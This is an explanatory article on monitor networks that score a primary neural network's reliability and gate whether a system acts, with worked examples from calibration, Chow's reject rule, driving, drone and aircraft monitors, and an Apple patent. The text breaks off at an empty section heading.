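# Monitor networks that judge a primary network's confidence and decide whether a system acts

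## How a monitor network decides whether a system acts

A monitor network is a neural network that estimates how reliable another neural network's current output is. The other network, called the primary network, does the system's main task, such as labeling an X-ray, steering a vehicle or answering a question. The system acts on the primary network's output only when the monitor's estimate of its reliability meets a fixed threshold. Otherwise, the system takes a more cautious course, such as slowing down, switching to a simpler controller or asking a person.

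Both networks are programs that turn an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training on examples, not a programmer, sets the many adjustable numbers in those layers. A monitor addresses the problem that such networks, though often very accurate, are sometimes wrong with no outward sign of it.

Engineers have tried monitor networks on road vehicles, drones, taxiing aircraft, medical images, robot arms and language models. The earliest of these designs dates from 1992. The rule for when a system should act is much older and comes from machines that read printed characters on cheques.

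### From input to fallback

In a car with a camera, the primary network takes the camera image as input and produces an output such as "road clear". The monitor network takes in the same image, the values inside the primary network as it processes the image, or the finished output, and returns one number. A gate, which may be a single line of code, compares that number with the threshold and either passes the output to the brakes and steering or withholds it, in which case the fallback takes over.

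The right fallback depends on the job. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and that a doctor should take over when a diagnosis network has low confidence. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) adds the simplest option, sounding an alarm.

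A monitor can produce either a confidence score or a failure score. A high confidence score means that the primary network's output is probably right, and the gate lets the system act when the score reaches the threshold. A high failure score means that the output is probably wrong or that a task is going badly, so the gate lets the system act only while the score stays below the threshold. Readers who confuse the two can easily misread a table of results.

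Many monitors are added to a primary network that engineers already have. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes a popular approach, which is to train the primary network first and then train a second component on where the first tends to be inaccurate. Because the primary network is trained without regard to which cases the gate will withhold, its training cannot focus on the cases that remain. Adding the monitor changes which outputs the system acts on, but it does not make the primary network more accurate.

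### The confidence a network already states

Many primary networks are classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. A classifier computes a raw score for each label, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 for "clear", "cyclist" and "pedestrian" become roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. The network outputs the label with the largest share, here "clear", and uses that share, 84%, as its confidence score.

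Softmax makes the shares look like probabilities, but a network may not be right 84% of the time when its confidence is 84%. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In an example from Guo and colleagues, 80 of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. To check a network's calibration, one sorts its predictions on labelled test data into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of correct predictions there. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

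They ran this check on an older five-layer network and a modern 110-layer one, both trained to sort photographs into 100 classes. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence substantially exceeded its accuracy.

Guo and colleagues start their explanation with the penalty that training reduces, which for each training example is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. A large network soon labels almost every training example correctly, but the penalty can still shrink. Raising the probability of a correct label from 90% to 99%, for example, cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. So training keeps raising confidence after the network has little left to learn about the labels. During part of one run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty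 on those images rose. Guo and colleagues claim that size and overconfidence are closely associated, but not that they have proved size causes overconfidence.

The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by one number, $T$, before softmax. With $T = 2$, the scores above become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the stated confidence falls from 84% to 63%. Engineers choose $T$ using labelled examples held out of training. The winning label stays the same, so accuracy does not change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective correction to apply after training.

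### Why add a second network

A second network is sometimes redundant, because the primary network outputs its own confidence and dividing by one number can correct it. Spiess, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Compensate Photovoltaic Power Fluctuations from Images of the Sky*, built a gate without a second network for a solar power plant whose battery smooths out the dips when clouds pass. Their network takes in pictures of the sky and picks one of three actions: follow the ordinary controller, raise the plant's output as fast as the rules allow, or lower it as fast as they allow. The plant takes the network's action only if the network's confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise the ordinary controller acts.

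On validation data from a plant in Italy, the stated confidence closely matched the observed accuracy, so a monitor would have added little. With a confidence threshold of 0.7, the system achieved 4.35% of the reduction in battery use possible with perfect foresight. With a threshold below 0.6, it did worse than the ordinary controller alone, so even this small gain depended on the gate.

Some primary networks output no probability. A network that steers a car, for example, outputs an angle, such as three degrees to the left. The angle does not indicate how far off it may be, so the monitor has to produce the entire confidence estimate.

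Where a probability does exist, it may be badly calibrated, and correcting it with temperature scaling may not improve the gate's decisions. A gate that withholds the least reliable tenth of outputs depends only on the order of the scores, so any correction that preserves the order leaves the same outputs withheld. With more than two labels, temperature scaling can reorder cases slightly. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) tested its effect on three image classifiers of different sizes in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Temperature scaling improved the calibration of all three but left their distance from a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most, because averaging does change the order.

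A monitor can also change how the outputs are ranked, since it can use information inside the primary network that is missing from the final probability. The analysis by Rabanser and Papernot suggests testing whether this improves the ranking by training a second model to predict the primary network's mistakes. If no such model predicts them better than the stated confidence does, the stated confidence already ranks the outputs about as well as possible. Otherwise, the size of the model's advantage measures how far off the ranking was.

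Some systems need the confidence estimate before the primary network runs, since that network may be large and slow, or there may be several candidates to choose from. A small monitor that takes only the input can decide whether to run the primary network at all. A softmax probability can't be used for this because the primary network has to run to produce it.

Finally, the output may be a whole map or sequence. A network that marks out road, pavement and people in a street scene gives every pixel a label and a confidence. Corbière and colleagues train a monitor that produces a matching map of confidence scores. They discard the labels of pixels that score below the threshold and train a new network on the rest. A language model's answer or a robot arm's movement may also come with many separate confidences, or with none. The system still needs a single decision, which a monitor can learn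 to make from examples of success and failure.

### Low confidence and wrong output

Whether an output is wrong is a different question from whether its stated confidence is low. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network gives 1,000 outputs a confidence of 90%. About 100 of them are wrong, but they have the same stated confidence as the other 900. The gate has to handle each output individually, and calibration only describes the outputs as a group.

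Corbière and colleagues attribute part of the problem to defining a classifier's confidence as its largest softmax probability, which tends to be high whether or not the predicted label is correct. In their tests on small photographs, the confidences of right and wrong answers overlapped considerably, so they train their monitor to estimate the probability of the correct label instead. Calibration does not eliminate confident errors either. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applied temperature scaling to every classifier before searching for confident errors, so that those it found would be systematic mistakes rather than results of poor calibration.

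A monitor can also check whether the input is unusual, as a substitute for judging whether the primary network's answer is right, because networks tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated a perfect novelty detector, which withholds every image from outside the training distribution and passes every image from inside it. They tested it on 27 sets of outside images and two network designs. The sets most favourable to the detector showed kinds of object for which the primary network had no label, so every answer on them was bound to be wrong. Even with those sets, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases, because the network also made mistakes on images from inside the training distribution.

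The detector missed a larger share when the outside images were blurred, brightened, pixelated or deliberately altered to fool the network. It also withheld many good answers. One step of extra brightness lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so a detector that treated all the brightened images as unusual would have rejected four right answers for every wrong one it stopped. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is familiar. That seems the right standard, because a monitor's job is to predict errors, and an unusual input is only evidence it can use to do so.

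### Chow's rule

If a monitor returns the probability that the current output is wrong, the gate needs a threshold above which it withholds the output. In 1957, at the Burroughs Corporation, C. K. Chow worked out how to set this threshold for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink. The machines could "reject" a character, which meant sending it for a rescan or for a person to inspect. Chow returned to the problem in 1970 at IBM. Ashok Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

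The argument needs only a comparison of two average costs. Let an error cost $C_e$, let withholding cost $C_w$, and let a correct action cost nothing. Write $p$ for the probability that this output is wrong. Acting costs $p\,C_e$ on average, because the system pays $C_e$ a fraction $p$ of the time. Withholding costs $C_w$ whether the output was right or wrong. Acting is therefore cheaper when

$$p\,C_e < C_w, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < \frac{C_w}{C_e}.$$

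If withholding has a loss of 1 and an error has a loss of 20, the limit is 1/20, or 5%, so the system should act when the probability of being right is at least 95%. At exactly 95% the two choices have the same expected loss, and the system acts under Chow's rule. If correct actions also have a loss $C_c$, subtracting it from the other two losses gives a limit of $(C_w - C_c)/(C_e - C_c)$.

The threshold depends only on the costs of an error and of withholding an output. The difficulty of the task and the quality of the primary network affect only how often the gate withholds. If an error costs twice as much as withholding, the threshold is 50%, and with two labels the gate never withholds anything, because the more likely label always has a probability of at least one half. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the cost of withholding varies from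 input to input. That suits vehicles, because an unplanned stop is far more dangerous in the fast lane than in a car park.

Chow's rule assumes that $p$ is correct, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the exact probabilities cannot be known in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is not optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class as a remedy.

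*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. With an error cost of 1 and a withholding cost of 0.2, the threshold is 80%, so the system should act whether the true probability of being right is 88% or 96%. A monitor can therefore be quite inaccurate far from the threshold, as long as it puts outputs on the correct side.

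### Ten thousand outputs

Real monitors misclassify some outputs. Suppose a primary network produces 10,000 outputs, 500 of them wrong, and the monitor flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones.

The gate catches 400 of the 500 errors and lets through the other 100, which are missed failures. It also flags 950 of the 9,500 correct outputs, which are false alarms. The gate withholds 400 + 950 = 1,350 outputs, and the system acts on the other 8,650. The system's coverage, the share of cases in which it acts, is 86.5%. Its selective risk, the error rate among those cases, is 100 out of 8,650, or about 1.2%, compared with an error rate of 5% without the gate.

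With the same penalties as before, 1 for withholding an output and 20 for an error, acting on every output gives a total penalty of 500 × 20 = 10,000. With the gate, the total is 1,350 for the withheld outputs plus 100 × 20 = 2,000 for the missed failures, or 3,350, which is about two thirds lower.

Yet only 400 of the 1,350 alarms, about 30%, are real, so a person who checks the withheld cases will find that the primary network was right in about seven out of ten. This can happen even with a decent monitor when the base rate, the share of outputs that are wrong, is low. Here there are nineteen times as many correct outputs as wrong ones, so flagging a tenth of the correct outputs produces more alarms than flagging four fifths of the wrong ones.

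The effect gets stronger as the primary network gets better. If the same monitor is used with a network that makes only 50 errors in 10,000 outputs, it catches 40 of them and raises 995 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of alarms are real. Acting on every output would cost 50 × 20 = 1,000. With the gate, the cost is 1,035 for the withheld outputs plus 200 for the ten missed failures, or 1,235, so the gate is a net loss. At these costs and detection rates, the break-even point is about 65 errors in 10,000. Anyone who improves the primary network therefore has to reset the threshold.

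The calculation also assumes a fixed loss when the system withholds an action. A fallback can make mistakes, so the average loss of 1 has to include them.

### Moving the threshold

The figures of 80% and 10% belong to one threshold. A stricter gate catches more errors and raises more false alarms, and a looser one does the reverse. For the network with 500 errors, suppose that the monitor's scores give these results as the gate tightens:

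| Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged | Outputs withheld | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% | 5.0% | 10,000 |
| 50% | 2% | 440 | 95.6% | 2.6% | 5,440 |
| 80% | 10% | 1,350 | 86.5% | 1.2% | 3,350 |
| 90% | 25% | 2,825 | 71.8% | 0.7% | 3,825 |
| 98% | 60% | 6,190 | 38.1% | 0.3% | 6,390 |

Plotting the selective risk column against the coverage column gives the risk-coverage curve. Each point on the curve represents a possible system built from the same two networks with a particular threshold.

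Further down the table, more outputs must be withheld to remove each error. The first 440 withheld outputs include 250 errors, more than half. The next 910 include 150, or 16%, and the 1,475 after that include 50, or 3.4%. Chow's limit for these costs was 5%, and the row with the lowest total cost is the last one before the share of errors among the additional withheld outputs drops below that limit. Chow's 1970 paper proves more generally that if the probabilities are correct and the gate withholds every output whose probability of error exceeds $t$, then withholding slightly more removes errors at a rate of $t$ per extra output withheld. Adding up those removals gives the error rate from the record of withheld outputs alone, without knowing which of the others were wrong. That would be very useful where labels are expensive, but the estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities.

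A single row of the table is a poor measure of a monitor, because a looser or stricter gate would give a different row. The common summary is the ROC-AUC, the probability that the monitor ranks a randomly chosen failure as more suspect than a randomly chosen success. It equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct outputs flagged. Random ranking scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an area of about 91%.

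A monitor has to achieve a higher ROC-AUC than the primary network's own stated confidence. Corbière and colleagues measured the ROC-AUC of that confidence at 91.2% for one network on photographs in 10 classes and at 85.9% for a network of the same design on photographs in 100 classes, which leaves limited room for improvement. ROC-AUC also does not depend on the base rate of errors. The monitor in the example has the same ROC-AUC whether the primary network makes 500 errors or 50, but the gate saves two thirds of the cost with 500 errors and loses money with 50.

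A perfect ranking would place every error below every correct output, so the gate could withhold exactly the 500 errors and act on the remaining 9,500 outputs without a mistake. Rabanser and Papernot measure a real system by how far it falls short of this ideal at each level of coverage. In the example, the shortfall at 86.5% coverage is the entire selective risk of 1.2%, because a perfect ranking would let no errors through at that coverage.

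Chow's rule sets a threshold only if designers can put a number on the harm of an error, and often they cannot. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes two alternatives. Designers can set a maximum selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. A hospital might prefer to limit the risk, while a clinic with one specialist to review the withheld cases might have to set a minimum coverage. In both cases, the designer reads the threshold off a curve measured on labelled examples, sometimes with a statistical guarantee.

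That curve describes only the data it was measured on. Rabanser and Papernot measured how it moves under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data. They used photographs with increasing amounts of artificial corruption, and tissue images for cancer detection from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. The curve fell further below the ideal as the corruption increased, because more of the wrong answers came with high confidence. A threshold that held the selective risk to 1.2% on the designer's own data can let through many more errors on other data without warning.

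## Judging the input: a driving network in 1992 and a drone in 2016

Since a steering angle comes with no probability, engineers first looked for signs of trouble in the input, such as an overexposed image or one unlike the training data. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built two early systems that did this. The 1992 system measured how closely each road image resembled a driving network's training data. The 2016 system used a monitor trained on images that had caused a drone's vision system to fail.

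### Rebuilding the road image

ALVINN was a small neural network that steered the Navlab, a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon. Its input was a camera image of 30 rows by 32 columns, and its 30 output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. A hidden layer with far fewer units than the image's 960 pixels connected the two. A person trained the network by driving for about three minutes over a quarter to half a mile of road, which produced several hundred images paired with the person's steering.

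A network with so few hidden units cannot encode every detail of an image. During training, the units learn to respond to features that recur in the training images, such as road edges and lane markings. A road with a different number of lanes has features they cannot encode accurately.

*Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (Pomerleau, 1992) used this limitation to estimate the network's reliability. Pomerleau gave the network a second set of outputs, also 30 by 32, and trained them to reproduce the input image from the same hidden units that produced the steering. The network reproduces images similar to its training images nearly intact but distorts unusual ones. The second set of outputs shares its hidden units with the steering outputs, so it is not yet a separate monitor network.

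Pomerleau measured the match between the input image $I$ and the reconstruction $R$ by their correlation:

$$\rho(I,R) = \frac{\overline{IR} - \bar{I}\,\bar{R}}{\sigma_I\,\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar{I}$ and $\bar{R}$ are the average pixel values of the two images, $\overline{IR}$ is the average of the products of matching pixels, and $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations, which measure contrast. The result, $\rho$, is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated images, and it serves as a confidence score. Pomerleau called $1 - \rho$ the reconstruction error, and it serves as a failure score.

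The distance between the two sets of pixel values, the obvious alternative to correlation, can be large even on a familiar road, because the reconstruction may differ from the input in overall brightness or contrast. Suppose the reconstruction shows the right picture, but slightly darker and at half the contrast, so that $R = 0.5I - 0.1$. The distance is then large, but the correlation is exactly 1. The factor of 0.5 appears in both the numerator and $\sigma_R$ and cancels, and subtracting the averages removes the shift of 0.1.

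### Slowing down and switching networks

Pomerleau tested the method on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a one-lane path and became a two-lane street. He measured steering error as the difference between the curve the network chose and the curve a person drove at the same point. The reconstruction error and the steering error had a correlation of 0.92. At a fork and on the two-lane street, neither of which resembled the training images, the network reconstructed the image badly and steered wrongly.

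The correlation of 0.92 comes from one short drive in which the road type changed midway. If both errors are low on the familiar road and high on the unfamiliar one, that difference alone produces a high correlation. The test is much weaker evidence that reconstruction error can identify the moments when the network performs badly on a familiar road.

The simplest use of the estimate was to set the vehicle's speed. The Navlab drove faster when the reconstruction was better and slowed gradually as it worsened, with no threshold. The system also used the estimate to locate itself on a rough map. When the map showed an intersection ahead, a sharp rise in reconstruction error indicated that the vehicle had reached it.

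A third use was to choose among several networks, each trained for one kind of road. The system ran them in parallel and steered with the one that reconstructed the current image best. In this way the Navlab drove itself on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. Engineers could train each network alone and add it without retraining the others. Each network's score is also meaningful on its own, so poor reconstructions from all of them indicate that none suits the road.

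Pomerleau's method works because the network has few hidden units and was trained on a narrow range of images, which together prevent it from encoding arbitrary images. He cautioned that a larger network might reconstruct an unfamiliar road well and still steer off it. The journal version, *Reliability Estimation for Neural Network Based Autonomous Driving* (Pomerleau, 1994), still limits the method to "a restricted class" of networks.

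Reconstruction also forces the hidden units to encode details that are irrelevant to steering, which could make the steering worse. Pomerleau had not observed this in tests. Using separate hidden units for the reconstruction would remove the risk, but it was unclear whether the reconstruction error would still predict steering errors.

### Learning which images cause failures

A measure of familiarity may miss images that are familiar but still difficult, such as a view into low sun. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, therefore trained a monitor on actual failures. Their drone flew between trees using a single forward-facing camera. The primary system, a geometric algorithm rather than a neural network, estimated depth by comparing successive frames and built a rough three-dimensional map. A planner scored 78 possible five-metre paths by collision risk and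 progress toward the goal, and the drone followed the best one. A depth error could make a path through a tree look clear.

To train the monitor, the researchers needed to know how well the primary system had done on each image, but labeling hours of forest video by hand was impractical. They rigidly mounted a stereo camera, which measures depth from the difference between two simultaneous views, beside the single camera. During data-collection flights, software built one map from the single camera and another from the stereo pair, and used each to label the paths as clear or blocked. The performance score for each image was the share of paths on which the two labels matched. Nobody had to label the images by hand, though any errors in the stereo depth carried over into the scores.

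The dataset had 60,000 images, taken in several places in summer and winter. Daftry and colleagues used 50,000 for training and 10,000 for validation, and kept each continuous stretch of video within one set. A random split would have put nearly identical neighbouring frames in both sets, which makes a monitor look better than it is.

The monitor has two streams of layers. One takes a single frame, and the other takes optical flow, a record of how far each part of the image has moved between frames, over several consecutive frames. The optical flow lets the monitor respond to a sudden rotation that no single frame would reveal. Each stream has five convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, followed by two layers that combine them. A final shared layer merges the streams into one list of features. A support vector machine, a simple model that computes a weighted sum of these features,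 returns a failure score between 0 and 1. There were too few forest data to train everything from scratch, so the single-frame stream started from a network trained on ordinary photographs, and the motion stream from one trained on about 20,000 video clips of human actions.

When the score exceeded 0.5, the drone abandoned its planned path and began a three-second emergency manoeuvre. It moved sideways, up or down without turning, and resumed normal planning once the score had improved. Daftry and colleagues chose these movements because rotation and bad exposure were known causes of failure in their depth system. The manoeuvre therefore gathered images that the primary system could use, as well as avoiding a collision.

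Every experiment used a threshold of 0.5. The score of a support vector machine need not be a probability, so Chow's rule cannot be used to interpret this threshold. If the score were a probability, the rule would imply that an error is only twice as bad as withholding, which seems far too low when the error may be a crash and withholding takes three seconds. A threshold based on the measured harm from crashes and delays might have been quite different.

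### The drone's results

The depth algorithm already had its own confidence measure, the variance of its depth estimate at each pixel. Daftry and colleagues averaged this variance over the image and compared the result with their monitor's score. They ranked the test images by each score and measured the average map error among the images kept, much as in a risk-coverage curve. The monitor did better than the variance, even though it had no access to the depth calculation.

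Daftry and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other depth systems, one of them a neural network. For the least accurate system, the variance ranked images only slightly better than chance, while the monitor remained useful. An unreliable system can evidently produce an unreliable estimate of its own uncertainty. They still recommended combining the variance with the monitor's output where a system has the computing resources for both.

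In the flight tests, the drone flew at 1.5 metres per second on a light tether, and a pilot took over whenever it would otherwise have crashed. With the monitor, it averaged more than 1,000 metres, or about eleven minutes, between interventions. This was significantly farther than without the monitor, and the difference was larger where the trees were closer together.

During one flight, the alarms occurred on overexposed images, during strong rotations, and over a type of open ground that was new to the system. The drone had no source of correct depth measurements on these flights, so there is no count of false alarms. The distance flown between interventions does not measure them either, because a drone that dodges unnecessarily can still fly a long way without crashing.

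### What is lost by ignoring the output

The drone's monitor took only the input, so the drone could reject a frame without first computing its depth map. The monitor also needs no access to the primary system's code or internal values, so engineers can use the same design with different systems.

The drawback of reading only the image is that the monitor has no information about what the primary system did. If two steering networks receive the same image, the monitor gives both the same score, even if one has a fault from training. It also cannot detect that a network has handled a difficult image correctly, so it raises a false alarm.

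Training on failures reduces this problem because the scores then reflect the kinds of image that cause a particular primary system to fail. If engineers replace that system, the scores are out of date. A separate reconstruction network learns only what normal images look like, and nothing about how well the primary system steers.

### Setting the threshold from normal driving

Labels like Daftry's require examples of failure, but a carmaker may have thousands of hours of uneventful driving and hardly any crashes. Stocco and Calzana (2019) therefore returned to reconstruction in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. Their monitor, SelfOracle, is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Reconstruction now has its own hidden units in a separate network, a step Pomerleau had left open.

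SelfOracle's failure score is the average squared difference between the pixels of the image and those of its reconstruction. After training the autoencoder on normal driving, Stocco and Calzana computed this error for every training image and fitted a gamma distribution to the results. A gamma distribution is a curve for positive quantities that often has a long tail of high values. They then chose an acceptable false-alarm rate $\varepsilon$ and set the threshold $\theta$ so that this share of the curve lay above it:

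$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$$

$F$ gives the share of normal errors below a given value, and $F^{-1}$ gives the value below which a given share of them falls. In the example, the fitted curve has an average error of about 0.038. A false alarm rate of 5% gives a threshold of about 0.056, and a rate of 1% gives about 0.065. In use, SelfOracle averages the error over recent frames so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm.

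This method needs neither examples of failure nor an estimate of how harmful a failure would be. But the designer can choose only how often the monitor will mistakenly interrupt normal driving, and finds out later how many failures it misses.

Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle with three steering networks in a driving simulator made by the online school Udacity. They trained everything in sunny conditions, then added darkness, rain, fog and snow of varying strength. An alarm counted only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The variant that caught the most failures at the 5% setting gave these results:

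| Chosen false-alarm rate | Failures caught | False alarms in sunny conditions | False alarms in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the detailed results give 4.6% at that setting. False alarms stayed within the chosen rate in sunny conditions, but in changed weather they rose to more than twice the 5% setting and about five times the 1% setting, because many unusual images did not lead to a crash. At the 5% setting, SelfOracle raised 1,432 alarms in changed conditions, and only 405 of them preceded a failure.

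DeepRoad, an earlier method that compares each image with stored training images, caught 33% of failures at the same setting. Another variant of SelfOracle, which predicted each frame from the frames before it, ranked images almost as well as the best variant, with a ROC-AUC of 91.5% against 92.4%. But the fitted curve set its threshold so high that it caught only 10% of failures and raised no false alarms in sunny conditions.

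Stocco and Calzana ran the monitor on recorded images, so no simulated car slowed down or stopped in response. They found that SelfOracle worked almost as well six seconds before a failure as just before it. But their weather effects built up gradually, which they cautioned may have made early warning easier than it would be on a real road.

### When the steering network is at fault

A monitor that judges images has an advantage in bad weather, because the cause of the failure is visible. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) also used recordings of deliberately faulty steering networks that drove in sunshine and sometimes left the road. SelfOracle caught 95% of failures in extreme weather and 84% in milder weather, but only 57% of those caused by faulty networks.

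SelfOracle detected 82% of the failures one second before a faulty network left the road, but only 41% three seconds before. This timing suggests that it detected the failures through their effect on the input. As the car drifts toward the edge, the camera's view presumably becomes unusual. By then, much of the time to react has gone.

Grewal and colleagues compared SelfOracle with an ensemble, a set of steering networks trained from different random starting points. The ensemble's failure score is how much the networks' steering angles differ. An ensemble of five caught 92% of the failures caused by faulty networks and all of those in extreme weather. But in extreme weather, only 42% of its alarms were correct, compared with 72% of SelfOracle's.

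The researchers had to train new networks for the ensembles and kept only those that drove without mistakes. On the recordings of faulty networks driving, the ensemble therefore seems to have measured the healthy networks' uncertainty about the images, not the faulty network's. The ensemble's uncertainty, too, may have depended on the car's unusual position on the road.

The test also shows that judging the input does not always save computation. SelfOracle's autoencoder took 12.8 milliseconds per image, while the five steering networks together took 2.5 because each was so small. Judging only the input saves computation when the primary system is large and the monitor is small.

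### Driving and flight monitors in 2025 and 2026

Later systems mostly compare features instead of pixels. Features are the lists of numbers that a large pretrained network computes from an image. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, computed features for a driving system's training images and modelled their distribution. A new image receives a low confidence score if its features fall where training images are rare. The version that needs the least computation only measures the angle between the new image's features and the average of the training features. These monitors were better than earlier methods at identifying street scenes made unusual by fog, changed lighting or strange objects. Discarding low-scoring images also improved the results of a network that labels every pixel of a street scene.

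Features can make a similar difference for data from other vehicle sensors. In *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026), a standard anomaly detector had a ROC-AUC of 52% on the original data and 86% on features from a trained network. With those features, it still caught only 27% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 54% at 5%. Performance at low false-alarm rates matters most to the operator of a large fleet, because people can review only a limited number of alarms.

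Combining evidence over time is a simple way to reduce false alarms. *LSRE* (2025) tested a driving-risk monitor on 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, so every alarm was false. The monitor flagged 8.29% of frames, or about two and a half minutes. A filter that stops brief fluctuations in the score from switching the alarm on and off reduced this to 0.98%, or about 18 seconds. The test included no dangerous events, so it does not show how much the filter delays a real warning.

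Some drone monitors use inputs other than the camera image. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) applies an autoencoder to a drone's flight-control behaviour, so a high reconstruction error means the drone is flying unusually. This gives the monitor some evidence of what the primary system is doing. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a monitor for air taxis, cargo boats and road taxis. The monitor starts from a list of objects the vehicle has detected and looks for points along the planned route where those objects could cause a failure. An unusual but harmless object would not create such a point.

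Two studies from 2026 tested whether unusual images predict errors. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) monitored a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their input check used no neural network. It measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training data.

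The runway network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The check rejected about 20% of the images that produced errors and about 19% of those that produced correct answers, so rejecting a random fifth of the images would have worked nearly as well. Under heavy artificial noise, it stopped every error because it rejected every image. In thick artificial fog, the network was still right on 71% of images, but the check rejected 94% of those. On the ordinary images, a second monitor, which used the network's internal values, caught about as many errors with fewer than half as many false alarms, but it caught only 6% of the errors under the heavy noise.

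In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) obtained an even clearer result for a network that plans a car's path. They counted a planned path as a failure if it differed from a human driver's by more than two metres on average, or if it led to a collision that the human driver's path avoided. A score for how unusual the front camera's image features were had a ROC-AUC of 50.0%, which is chance level. The planner evidently failed no more often in unusual-looking scenes than in ordinary ones.

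On another task, drawing a map of nearby lanes, the images were more informative. The best image-novelty score reached 67.9%, and a monitor trained on the network's errors reached 75.3% with the same image features. This supports Daftry and colleagues' decision to have the drone's monitor learn from failures instead of measuring how familiar the images are.

High scores can also hide a problem like the one with ALVINN's test road. When Advani and colleagues defined failure as a planned path heading in the wrong direction, the driving command alone (such as an instruction to turn) predicted failures with a ROC-AUC of 79.5%. These errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor can score well just by detecting turns. Within sharp curves, where a warning would be most useful, every monitor performed close to chance.

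For the broader definition of failure, the car's own motion and the driving command gave a ROC-AUC of 75.3% without any camera image. Adding the planner's chosen path raised this to 90.0%.

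## Apple's patent on a network that inspects another network

The lane-map and path-planning tests suggest that a monitor benefits from more than the camera image. Apple's patent *Inspection neural network for assessing neural network reliability* (Hu, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2021) describes a general design in which the monitor, called an inspection neural network, can read the primary network's input, output and intermediate values. The inventors filed a provisional application, which secures an early date for an invention, in December 2016. The US patent office granted patent 10,943,148 in March 2021.

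Hu and colleagues object to two existing ways of judging a network's output. One applies a fixed formula, such as a polynomial, to the values of the network's neurons. They consider this too simple to capture how the network reaches its output. The other relies on the network's stated confidence, which they consider biased because it comes from the same knowledge as the output.

### From the sensor to the controller

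In the patent's main example, a camera on a self-driving car takes a picture of the road. The primary network turns the picture into a map that gives each pixel a probability of showing drivable road. Meanwhile, software collects the data that the monitor needs to produce a reliability indicator, which is a confidence score. The map and the score then go to the controller, which steers and brakes.

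The monitor can also return several scores, one for each part of the map. A controller could then use the map close to the car and ignore it farther away.

In one claim of the patent, the controller generates a control signal once it has determined that the output is reliable. If the score is below a threshold, the car can ignore the map and wait for the next one. The car's software issues steering and braking instructions about every 40 milliseconds, and at 100 kilometres per hour the car covers about 1.1 metres in that time, so missing one map matters little if the next arrives that quickly. If the scores stay low, the car can slow down until they improve.

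Suppose a car has two cameras, one that works best by day and one that works best by night, each with its own primary network and monitor. When their maps conflict, the car can use the map with the higher score or average the two maps, weighted by their scores. For example, if a map with a score of 0.9 gives a pixel a probability of 20%, and a map with a score of 0.3 gives it 80%, the weighted average is 35%. If one camera's scores stay low over successive images, as the daytime camera's might after dark, the car can switch to the other camera.

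These comparisons work only if a score of 0.7 means the same for both cameras. If one monitor tends to give higher scores, the car will tend to use that camera's map even when it is worse. The patent includes no step to make the scores comparable, and it gives no threshold value or method for choosing one. Its fallbacks also keep the same driving software in control, whereas some later systems switch to a backup controller.

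### What the monitor can read

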